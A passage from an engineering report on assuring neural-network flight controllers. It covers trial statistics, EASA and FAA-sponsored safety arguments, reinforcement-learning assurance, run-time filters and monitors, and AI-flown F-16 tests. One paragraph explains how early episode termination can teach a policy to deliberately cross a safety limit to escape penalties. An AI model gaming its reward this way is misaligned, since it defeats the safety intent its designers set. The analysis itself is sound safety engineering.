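*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 trials without a failure therefore support the requirement at 95 percent confidence. If one trial fails, reaching the same confidence takes about 47,400 trials. Even if all of Sayyed and Sinha's 1,000 random starts had ended in recovery, they could show only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000 at that confidence.

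Koopman and Zammit-Mangion's training used 30,000 simulated flights over about 117 steps. At two minutes each, that many flights amount to 1,000 hours, which is impractical in a real aircraft but modest in a simulator.

In principle, engineers could instead use a mathematical bound on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. The second issue of a concept paper by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes a bound of the form

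gap < √( ( *d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ) ) / *N* ),

where *N* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and *d* measures the complexity of the family of models. If *d* were 14,000, roughly the number of weights in Marquis and Farhood's plainest network, getting the gap below 10⁻⁴ would take about 31 trillion examples. EASA likewise considers such bounds too loose for large networks at present. It notes that a large separate test set avoids the dependence on complexity, which is why 30,000 tests can do what trillions of training examples would be needed for here.

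### What the trials assume

The calculation holds only if the simulated encounters have the same mix of severities as real ones. Suppose a tester simulated stuck surfaces only up to Marquis and Farhood's limit of half deflection, but 1 in 100 real jams exceeded that limit and the controller lost the aircraft in every one of those. The controller could pass every trial and still fail in 1 percent of real encounters, which is 100 times the allowed rate.

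An error in the simulator has a similar effect. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits something that would make the controller fail in a tenth of real encounters, that chance alone adds 0.001 to the expected failure rate. This is ten times the allowance, and more trials in the same simulator do not reduce the added risk.

The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand flights through the same 50 recorded gusts provide much less information about gusts than 30,000 flights through different ones. Testing many controllers also raises the chance that one gets a perfect record by luck. If a developer trains 20 controllers that each fail in exactly 1 of 10,000 encounters, and gives each one 30,000 trials, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 64 percent. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set,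 so the developer may need a new one.

Even the estimate of how often the condition arises may be a guess. If the rudder jams ten times as often as expected, the allowance falls to 1 in 100,000 and the number of trials rises to 300,000. According to EASA, engineers should already, under existing guidance, allow for possible imprecision in component failure data in a way that does not compromise safety.

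Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. For software, they rely on a disciplined development process to keep programming errors rare. A learned controller also needs an argument about how it was developed, because successful simulated flights do not show that the simulator is accurate.

### A safety argument for a neural network

Paul and colleagues constructed such an argument in their July 2026 report, which is FAA-sponsored but not FAA policy. Their example is a hypothetical perception system, not a flight controller. After touchdown, three neural networks, each with its own camera, estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its angle to that line. A conventional flight management system uses these estimates to direct the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assume that the perception system's failure could be catastrophic, which places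 it at level A, the most demanding design assurance level.

The argument has to establish three properties:

- **Intent:** the component's requirements correctly and completely describe what people want it to do.
- **Correctness:** the component meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** nothing in the component beyond what the requirements call for has an unacceptable effect.

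If a flight controller's requirements include handling a jammed rudder, Correctness covers the jam as fully as level cruise, because abnormal conditions can be foreseeable too. It is easy to fall short of Intent, even in a small example. Paul and colleagues' requirements for the perception system and its network both include the angle to the runway but omit the distance from the centreline, which the network must also supply.

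Paul and colleagues derive requirements by tracing failures from the aircraft down to the network. The aircraft may steer wrongly because its perception system supplied misleading data, perhaps after a network misread a slightly noisy or tilted image because its training data contained none. They therefore require the training data to include all known variations of the input, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output under the foreseeable conditions. For a jammed rudder, this rule would require examples across the known range of angles, speeds and winds. It makes sense to set requirements on data because, as Delseny and colleagues explain, data largely determine what a learned component does, as instructions do for a conventional program.

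The rule puts a condition in the training data, but the network may still handle it badly. Paul and colleagues report tests of publicly available networks trained on flight-simulator images of a runway. The table gives the squared error in distance and angle combined, so lower is better.

| Training images | Error under overcast skies | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast only | 1.17 | 78.47 |
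| Night only | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| Morning, afternoon, overcast and night | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The network trained on the widest range of conditions was more accurate at night than any other network, including the night specialist, though it was less accurate than the overcast specialist under overcast skies. Its error at night was still nearly six times its error in overcast. The error score adds distance and angle together, so it does not show whether a night landing would stay on the runway.

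Paul and colleagues also separate the data for development from the data for qualification, the final check before certification. Both sets represent the same operating conditions, so they are statistically similar, but the developers and the people who qualify the network must not use each other's data. This prevents a network from passing because its developers tuned it to the test. The separation does not help if both groups work from the same incomplete list of conditions, such as one that omits the faster take-offs of cargo aircraft.

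### Protection against inputs the network has not seen

A filter in front of each network rejects images that differ too much from the training data. It cannot catch an ordinary-looking image that the network misreads, and the network has no other information to check its answer against. Paul and colleagues consider such errors inevitable because the possible conditions are effectively unlimited, and they classify the errors as failures if they could endanger the aircraft. A component downstream of the network must prevent any failure that requirements on the network cannot prevent.

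Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network. Engineers can trace ordinary code to the requirement it serves and remove code that serves none, but they cannot reliably do this with a network's weights. Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to list the failures the network could cause, then prevent or contain each one. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list complete.

In the researchers' example, the flight management system must announce a failure when the estimates from all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. They offer this as a simple illustration, and a real system would need more. The rule does not trigger if two networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same images. Ten cycles take one second at ten images a second, but ten seconds at one image a second, the rate at which the researchers collected the training images.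 The fully automatic version has no human supervisor to act on an announcement, so it would also need a safe action of its own.

Comparing outputs is even less useful for flight controllers. An aircraft has only one true distance from the centreline, but two good controllers may offset a jammed rudder with different combinations of aileron and thrust, so a disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong. Protection downstream of a controller therefore has to check what the commands will do to the aircraft, such as whether they will raise its angle of attack too far.

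### An argument for reinforcement learning

Paul and colleagues limit their argument to supervised learning, in which engineers can inspect the examples before training. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own examples by acting. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing assurance method to this setting.

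In the AMLAS-RL method, developers first set safety requirements for the system and translate them into requirements for the policy. They then plan the data, train the policy, have it verified and test it in the complete system. Each of the six stages produces part of a written safety argument, and after a failure at one stage the developers may have to return to an earlier one.

The data stage differs most from the original method. It replaces fixed datasets with three plans, for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy. This goes further than separating data, because two sets of flights from the same random generator tend to lack the same rare situations. An independent team can choose situations that the generator seldom produces.

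Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. The table shows their results. "Near the obstacle" means the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from it.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
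| Time in unsafe zones, in steps | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy appeared to meet all three requirements from random starting positions but missed two of them near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise the developers to return to the data stage and reconsider all three plans. Once the developers know about the difficult starting positions, those trials are no longer a hidden test, and the verification team needs new ones. A flight controller's failures could be missed in the same way if its tests mix ordinary flights with a few stalls close to the ground.

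Imrie and colleagues limit the time each mission may spend in unsafe zones but report the average over missions, which doesn't show whether every mission stayed within the limit. The average would be 15.5 steps if half the missions spent 5 steps in those zones and the other half spent 26. The success rates are also too close to the required rate to show whether the policies meet it. A policy with a true rate of 57 percent could plausibly score 60.8 percent in 500 trials, and one that met the requirement could score 57.6 percent in 250.

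The verification team also used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, and stated the requirements in a temporal logic that includes probabilities. The published definitions make state 2 a collision and state 3 arrival at the goal, but the formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3, which literally means that the vehicle must crash on most missions. The reported results suggest that the mistake is only in the write-up, but someone still needs to check that a formal requirement describes what the engineers want.

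### Aviation guidance in December 2026

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the third issue as a proposal.

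Concept papers are guidance, and binding rules need a separate process. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

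The second issue of the concept paper asks for several kinds of evidence about abnormal conditions:

- Operating scenarios must include degraded modes, in which the AI system does not perform as expected.
- Developers must identify edge cases, corner cases, outliers and novelties when they define the operational design domain.
- They must check that the model remains stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout that domain.
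- They must test the model in adverse conditions, with inputs from outside the domain and with inputs that someone has designed to mislead it.

A jammed rudder is not a degraded mode in this sense if the controller is working properly. The tests cover the jam only if the developers include it in the operating domain. EASA allows the learned component's domain to be narrower than the whole system's, so another component may have to handle the jam.

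EASA's general standard is that an AI system should be no riskier than an equivalent traditional one. This works well for ordinary flight, but it is a weak requirement in an emergency that traditional controllers handle badly. A separate limit on failures per encounter, like the one calculated above, would give the developer a more useful target. EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities also ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

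The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning and finish learning before they enter service. It will exclude components that the hazard assessment places above assurance level C, meaning those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Both limits exclude a controller trained by reinforcement learning and given full command of an airliner. Baomar and Bentley's imitation networks use a permitted training method, but their task would probably require assurance above level C. The committee plans to cover reinforcement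 learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE has set June 2027 as the target for a preliminary study of what that requires.

SAE International and EUROCAE's outline of the draft has no separate test for abnormal conditions. A conventional hazard assessment identifies the dangers, and requirements for the whole system then set the performance and data quality the learned component needs. A jammed rudder would therefore affect the component's requirements if the hazard assessment included it, but could otherwise go untested.

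### When a prepared condition counts as normal

The evidence supports the claim that a danger can become part of a controller's required task, though this takes more than training. It does not show that training for a danger makes it part of normal operation. The following six requirements are a synthesis of the guidance and experiments above, and no existing standard sets them out as a single test.

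1. **Defined bounds.** The engineers state which angles of jam the controller must handle, and at what speeds, weights and winds. They include limits on combinations, since a tolerable jam and a tolerable crosswind may be too much together.
2. **Physical recoverability.** The aircraft has enough control left to fly and land throughout those bounds.
3. **Training coverage.** The training data or simulated flights span the bounds, including the severe end. A reinforcement learning policy may also need starting states that it would otherwise learn to avoid.
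4. **Separate test data.** People who did not develop the controller test it under conditions that the developers have not seen, with enough trials to support the required failure rate.
5. **Recognition in flight.** The system can tell when the aircraft has left the bounds. A policy may cope with a jam without identifying it, but something has to detect a jam that is too severe for it.
6. **A way out.** If the controller cannot cope, there is a pilot or fallback that can, or a safe place to land within reach.

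Dally and van Kampen's retrained Citation controller falls well short of this. It trained with the rudder stuck at one angle and had no input identifying the jam and no fallback for a worse one. Its stable flight is evidence that the aircraft can be recovered at that angle, but the experiment did not include a landing. Have Leash, by contrast, had a safety pilot as a strong fallback before anyone had trained a network.

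A condition that meets all six requirements is still abnormal for the aircraft. Ailerons already offsetting a jammed rudder have less travel left for a gust, and a second failure would be harder to survive. Similarly, twin-engined airliners must be able to continue a take-off after losing an engine, and crews practise this regularly, but a crew that loses an engine still treats it as an emergency and lands.

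### When better handling leads to more encounters

Calling a condition normal can also change how often people fly into it. Suppose aircraft meet severe icing 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, and an untrained controller fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters. The accident rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Training cuts the failures to 1 in 10,000. The operator then relaxes its weather rules, and encounters become 20 times as frequent. The new accident rate is

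(20 × 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Failures per encounter have fallen tenfold, but total risk has doubled. Training reduces total risk only if failures per encounter fall by a larger factor than the number of encounters grows.

This objection applies most strongly to dangers that people can choose to avoid, such as ice and strong crosswinds. An airline that saw Baomar and Bentley's landing results might be tempted to land in winds that now close a runway. Having a controller that can handle a jammed rudder does not in itself make jams more frequent, but they might become so if an operator postponed inspections or flew with worn actuators.

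An operator can prevent the increase by keeping its old limits and treating the training only as protection against mistakes and bad luck. If the operator wants to relax the limits, the developer should set the requirement using the expected new rate of encounters. With 2 × 10⁻⁴ encounters per hour and the earlier budget of 10⁻⁹, the controller may fail in only 1 in 200,000 encounters, and showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 600,000 trials without a failure. The operator would then have to count encounters in service to check the forecast. Some extra exposure may be worth the risk, for instance when it lets a rescue helicopter reach people who would otherwise be left behind, but whoever makes that choice should know that the total risk has gone up.

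## Monitors and fallback control in flight

However well a controller does in tests, it may meet a condition in service that the tests missed. Run-time assurance puts a separate program between the controller and the aircraft, to check each command before the aircraft carries it out. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues planned for Have Leash, the learned network pursues the mission and the assurance program is responsible only for safety. In each control cycle, the program takes these steps:

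1. Read the aircraft's state and the command that the network proposes.
2. Predict whether that command would break a safety limit, now or later.
3. If it would not, pass the command on unchanged.
4. If it would, alter the command or replace it with a safe one.

### Switching and filtering

A switching system replaces the whole command with a backup manoeuvre, such as a level turn, and returns control to the network once the danger has passed. In a latched version, the backup stays in charge until the aircraft meets a stated condition, which prevents rapid changes back and forth. A filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe:

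*u*safe = the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*proposed‖², subject to *Bᵢ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every limit *i*.

Here *x* is the aircraft's state, *u*proposed is the network's command, and *u* is any command the aircraft could carry out. Each *Bᵢ* is a barrier constraint, defined as

*Bᵢ*(*x*, *u*) = d*hᵢ*/d*t* + α(*hᵢ*),

where *hᵢ* is the margin to limit *i*, which is zero at the limit and positive inside it. The derivative d*hᵢ*/d*t* is how fast the margin would change under command *u*. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. Far from a limit, the margin may therefore shrink quickly, but at the limit it may not shrink at all.

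Suppose the only limit is an altitude floor, the command *u* is a climb rate, and α(*h*) = 0.1*h*, where *h* is the height above the floor in feet and time is in seconds. Since *h* changes at the rate *u*, the constraint is *u* + 0.1*h* ≥ 0.

| Height above floor | Fastest permitted descent | Proposed descent | Descent after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ft | 30 ft/s | 20 ft/s | 20 ft/s |
| 300 ft | 30 ft/s | 50 ft/s | 30 ft/s |
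| 100 ft | 10 ft/s | 50 ft/s | 10 ft/s |
| 0 ft | 0 ft/s | 50 ft/s | 0 ft/s |

If the network keeps commanding a descent of 50 feet per second, starting 300 feet above the floor, the aircraft is 110 feet above the floor after 10 seconds and 15 feet above it after 30. The descent keeps slowing, and the aircraft never crosses the floor.

The example is too simple because it lets the aircraft change its vertical speed instantly. If the aircraft can accelerate upwards at no more than *a*, stopping a descent at speed *v* takes a height of *v*²/(2*a*). With *a* at 16 feet per second squared, about half of g, stopping a descent at 100 feet per second takes about 312 feet. An aircraft descending at that speed 300 feet above the floor is still within its limits, but no command can stop it from going below the floor. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem for a wingman that is still at a permitted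 distance from the lead but closing too fast to stop in time. The margin therefore has to account for the stopping distance, for example by using *h* = height − *v*²/(2*a*) during a descent.

A fault can make this margin wrong. If damage halves the available acceleration, stopping the same descent takes 625 feet, and a filter designed for the undamaged aircraft will intervene too late. To protect the aircraft during a known fault, engineers have to include the fault in the filter's model as well as in the controller's training.

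### Handing over too late

A common kind of switching system simulates the untrusted controller a short time ahead and hands over to the backup if the simulated flight breaks a limit. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with three states. The backup can hold the system in the starting state indefinitely. The untrusted controller moves it to a middle state, which is still safe, but from there both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A switching system that looks one step ahead approves the first move because the middle state is safe.

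This could happen to the descending aircraft. With a two-second lookahead, a system would let a descent at 100 feet per second continue until the aircraft was 200 feet above the floor. Even if the backup then pulled up as hard as it could, the aircraft would cross the floor at 60 feet per second. A four-second lookahead would be enough for the healthy aircraft, but not for the one with half the acceleration. Miller and colleagues make the general point by adding more states between the middle state and the unsafe one, which can make the path longer than any given lookahead.

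Their correction, which other researchers already knew, is to switch at the edge of the recoverable set instead of the edge of the safe set. A set *R* is recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the backup, started anywhere in *R*, keeps the system in *R*. The untrusted controller may act only if its next step also ends in *R*. A system that starts in *R* therefore stays there whichever controller acts, and never becomes unsafe.

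This rule can be too cautious. In another three-state example, the untrusted controller can return safely from the middle state but the backup cannot. The middle state is therefore outside *R*, and the rule never lets the untrusted controller act, although it would have been safe throughout. The rule could block a controller trained for recovery in the same way, since such a controller is meant to return from states that an ordinary backup cannot handle.

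Miller and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose between the two controllers. It earned a reward of 1 for each step with the untrusted controller, and a penalty for an unsafe state of

−*r*max / ( γⁿ (1 − γ) ),

where *r*max is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and *n* is the number of steps in a run. The most that any run can earn is *r*max/(1 − γ), and dividing by γⁿ cancels the discount on a violation at the very end. With their γ of 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500. In a simulation of aircraft following a leader among obstacles, the learned switch used the untrusted controller 86 to 89 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for a method that calculates all the states the aircraft might reach.

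A policy that maximises this reward is safe if any safe policy exists, but training may not find one. The learned switch had no violations in 100 randomised runs of each scenario, which at 95 percent confidence rules out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

The two lookahead methods broke the safety limit in some simulations of one car following another. Miller and colleagues connect these failures with their counterexample, but they also write that they had calculated the recoverable set for this scenario and used it, which should have prevented the failures according to their proof. The proof covers only runs that begin inside the recoverable set, so one possible explanation is that the altered starting positions were outside it.

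### A filter on a real F-16

It is hard to calculate a recoverable set for a whole aircraft in advance. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this by repeatedly simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and completes the manoeuvre, the current state is recoverable. Their backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, and the margin *m* is the smallest margin along the simulated path or at its end. The aircraft then receives the command

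*u* = (1 − λ) *u*pilot + λ *u*backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, *m*)),

where β sets how close to a limit the backup begins to take over. For example, if λ is 0.75, the pilot asks for 0.6 g to descend and the backup calls for 1.4 g, the aircraft gets 1.2 g. This blending takes less computing than searching for the smallest safe change.

Flight tests of the method took place in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. A human pilot gave the commands and deliberately tried to break the altitude and airspace limits. The system kept the aircraft within them in 14 tests over five flights. In one test, the pilot pushed against a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft bounced gently above it as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Blending in the backup's commands more forcefully would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control.

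The load on the aircraft exceeded its limit of 4 g by fractions of a g. The system limited the commanded load, but the actual load on a real aircraft can overshoot the command, which the system's simplified model does not account for. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a larger margin or a more detailed model.

The model also leaves out wind and sets the angle of attack to zero, so it cannot represent a stall. Speed dropped rapidly in some of the tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest preventing this by adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. A system that enforces only an altitude floor could make a stall worse by commanding a pull-up when the aircraft needs to lower its nose.

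### The three layers in Have Leash

Have Leash combines a filter, an envelope monitor and a safety pilot.

| Layer | What it checks | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Distance from the lead and from the airspace boundary | Makes the smallest safe change to the network's command | Jet wash, and false position reports that look reasonable |
| Envelope monitor | The aircraft's own state, such as angle of attack, sideslip, load and airspeed | Turns off the network and filter and gives control to the safety pilot | Other aircraft and the airspace boundary |
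| Safety pilot | The instruments, the view outside and the soft constraints, such as avoiding jet wash | Takes control | Anything the pilot notices too late |

The layers' limits have to be compatible. The monitor's limits are tighter than the aircraft's real ones, so the pilot has room to recover. The filter must work everywhere inside the monitor's limits, because at an angle of attack beyond its design range it might send an unsafe command. If the network flies the aircraft too close to the monitor's limits, sensor noise could end a test unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how far apart the filter's and monitor's limits should be.

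Some failures get past all three layers. If the lead reports a plausible but wrong position, the network and the filter both use it. The envelope monitor also receives the report, but it checks only whether the wingman's own state is within limits. Only the safety pilot could notice the error, and only while able to see the lead out of the window.

The pilot is also the fallback for the other two layers. If the envelope monitor switches off the network while the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, control passes to someone who cannot fly the aircraft. In the control diagram, the test engineer on board can request this switchover only by speaking to the pilot.

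A faulty display could have a similar result. If it wrongly shows that the monitor has not intervened, the pilot may believe the network is still flying when nobody is. The pilot's request to take over also passes through the envelope monitor, so Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor to default to pilot control when it develops a fault.

### When a monitor interrupts a recovery

These layers suit a network whose only task is to fly in formation, but a network trained to recover from danger could not do its job with them in place. Dally and van Kampen's Citation flew with a large sideslip after its rudder jammed, Demir and colleagues' jet trainer rolled upside down to recover from a steep climb, and Sayyed and colleagues' F-18 policy took over at an angle of attack of 71 degrees. A monitor with ordinary limits on sideslip, bank and angle of attack would have switched off all three controllers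 before they could finish, or even start. Tests with the monitor disabled would then be poor evidence of what the controller could do in service.

Have Leash would end its simulated training flights at its monitor's limits, so if the pilot or the monitor failed, the network would have to fly in conditions that its training had not covered.

Ending flights early can also train the policy to cross the limit if the reward consists only of penalties. Suppose a nearly stalled aircraft would lose 1 point a step for the next 200 steps while it recovered. If crossing the limit ends the flight with no further penalty, the policy scores better by stalling at once. Engineers can prevent this by making the penalty for crossing the limit larger than the total penalties the policy could avoid by ending the flight.

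Gatti (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, trained a controller for a simulated Cessna Citation and added a "shield" that checks angle of attack and load. When the aircraft nears a risky state, the shield replaces the controller's action with one from a second policy, which Gatti had already trained to stay within safe limits. The main controller has no direct information about those limits. In a simulated stepped descent, the shielded controller's average normalised tracking error was 24 percent, and it coped with severe turbulence and biased sensors. Because the shield is meant to keep the aircraft out of a stall, these results don't show whether the controller could recover from one.

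One remedy is a recovery mode with its own limits. Some limits, such as wing strength and ground height, always apply. Others mainly describe ordinary flight, and a recovery has to begin outside them. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Quantity | Ordinary flight | Stall recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Load | −1 to 2.5 g | −1 to 2.5 g |
| Height above the ground | More than 1,000 ft | More than 1,000 ft |
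| Angle of attack | Less than 12° | No fixed limit, but less than 12° within 5 seconds |
| Altitude error | Less than 200 ft | No limit |

The time limit in the third row ensures that the fallback takes over from a policy that is making no progress. A latched switch suits this mode because it would keep the recovery policy in control until the angle of attack had stayed low for, say, ten seconds. The monitor would also have to check that the aircraft has enough height to recover. The F-18 policy used about 4,000 feet to recover from its spin, so with a 1,000-foot minimum it should not attempt that recovery below 5,000 feet.

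A recovery mode can be dangerous if it starts at the wrong time. If the angle-of-attack sensor wrongly indicates a stall during a landing approach, the recovery policy may push the nose down close to the ground. The monitor should therefore check for other evidence of a stall, such as an unexpected loss of height, before it relaxes any limits.

Engineers could instead make the trained recovery policy the backup. This would enlarge the recoverable set to include states that only this policy can return from, removing the excess caution in Miller and colleagues' example. But the safety of the whole system would then depend on a neural network, which is what run-time assurance is meant to avoid. The policy would need strong evidence that it is safe, such as tens of thousands of independent trials without a failure.

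Whichever remedy they choose, engineers should start some training flights beyond the ordinary limits and let others continue after crossing them. They should also test the policy with the monitor and filter it will use in flight. Have Leash would compare a network trained with the filter switched on and one trained without it. The comparison is useful because a network that always trains behind a filter is never trained on the results of its own unsafe commands. It may come to depend on the filter, which the test aircraft's crew can turn off.

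### An argument for military certification

A filter may also make a neural network easier to certify. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examined two sections of MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria, and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for developers to evaluate software for its contribution to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify all of the system's functions.

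The usual reasoning has the form

*C* ∧ *V* ∴ *S*,

meaning that if engineers have verified the controller (*C*) and the vehicle (*V*), the aircraft is safe (*S*). For a neural network, *C* is impractical to establish. With a filter, the reasoning becomes

*C*′ ∧ *R* ∧ *V*′ ∴ *S*,

where *R* stands for the verified filter, and *C*′ and *V*′ are simpler sets of properties of the controller and vehicle. Every command from the network passes through the filter, and the filter sends on only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. The combined system therefore satisfies them even when the network proposes something unsafe.

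Most of the work is establishing *R*. Engineers must show that they have stated each constraint correctly, modelled the aircraft and its disturbances well enough, derived the barrier functions without error and allowed for delays. They must also show that the filter can satisfy all the constraints at once and compute its answer in time. Rowanhill and colleagues still ask for simulations of typical and extreme cases, and for the usual protection against equipment faults. They offer a way to organise the evidence for certification but do not report that any aircraft has been certified with it.

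For criterion 14.3.3, the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. A filter like the one in Have Leash would cover collisions with the lead and departures from the permitted airspace. It would not cover lost data, failure to carry out the plan, or loss of control caused by ice, jet wash or a stall. In their report for the FAA, Paul and colleagues similarly call for protection downstream of a network against each failure that could endanger the aircraft, and a filter for two hazards would provide only part of that protection.

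The argument also defines a safe command as one that maintains the constraints if the aircraft carries it out correctly. An aircraft with a jammed rudder does not carry out rudder commands correctly, so however well engineers have trained the network to fly it, the conclusion does not apply unless they also build the jam into the vehicle model and the barrier functions.

### AI-flown F-16s in 2026

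In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, a joint programme with the Air Force that equips standard F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. The modified aircraft began flying in June to check that they worked properly and safely with the new equipment, according to *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, a release from the Air Force's materiel command (AFMC). Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the tests with an AI agent in control began a month later.

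The main safeguard DARPA describes is a human pilot, who stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The new equipment required no changes to the jet's core software. DARPA's announcement does not describe an automatic filter or envelope monitor, so it is not evidence about how well either would work with an AI pilot. In August, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the X-62, also under AI control, had used infrared data to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 jet.

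DARPA expects the VENOM tests to help human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Those aircraft will have nobody on board to use the switch, so they will need an automatic fallback or a remote operator whose radio link still works when something goes wrong.
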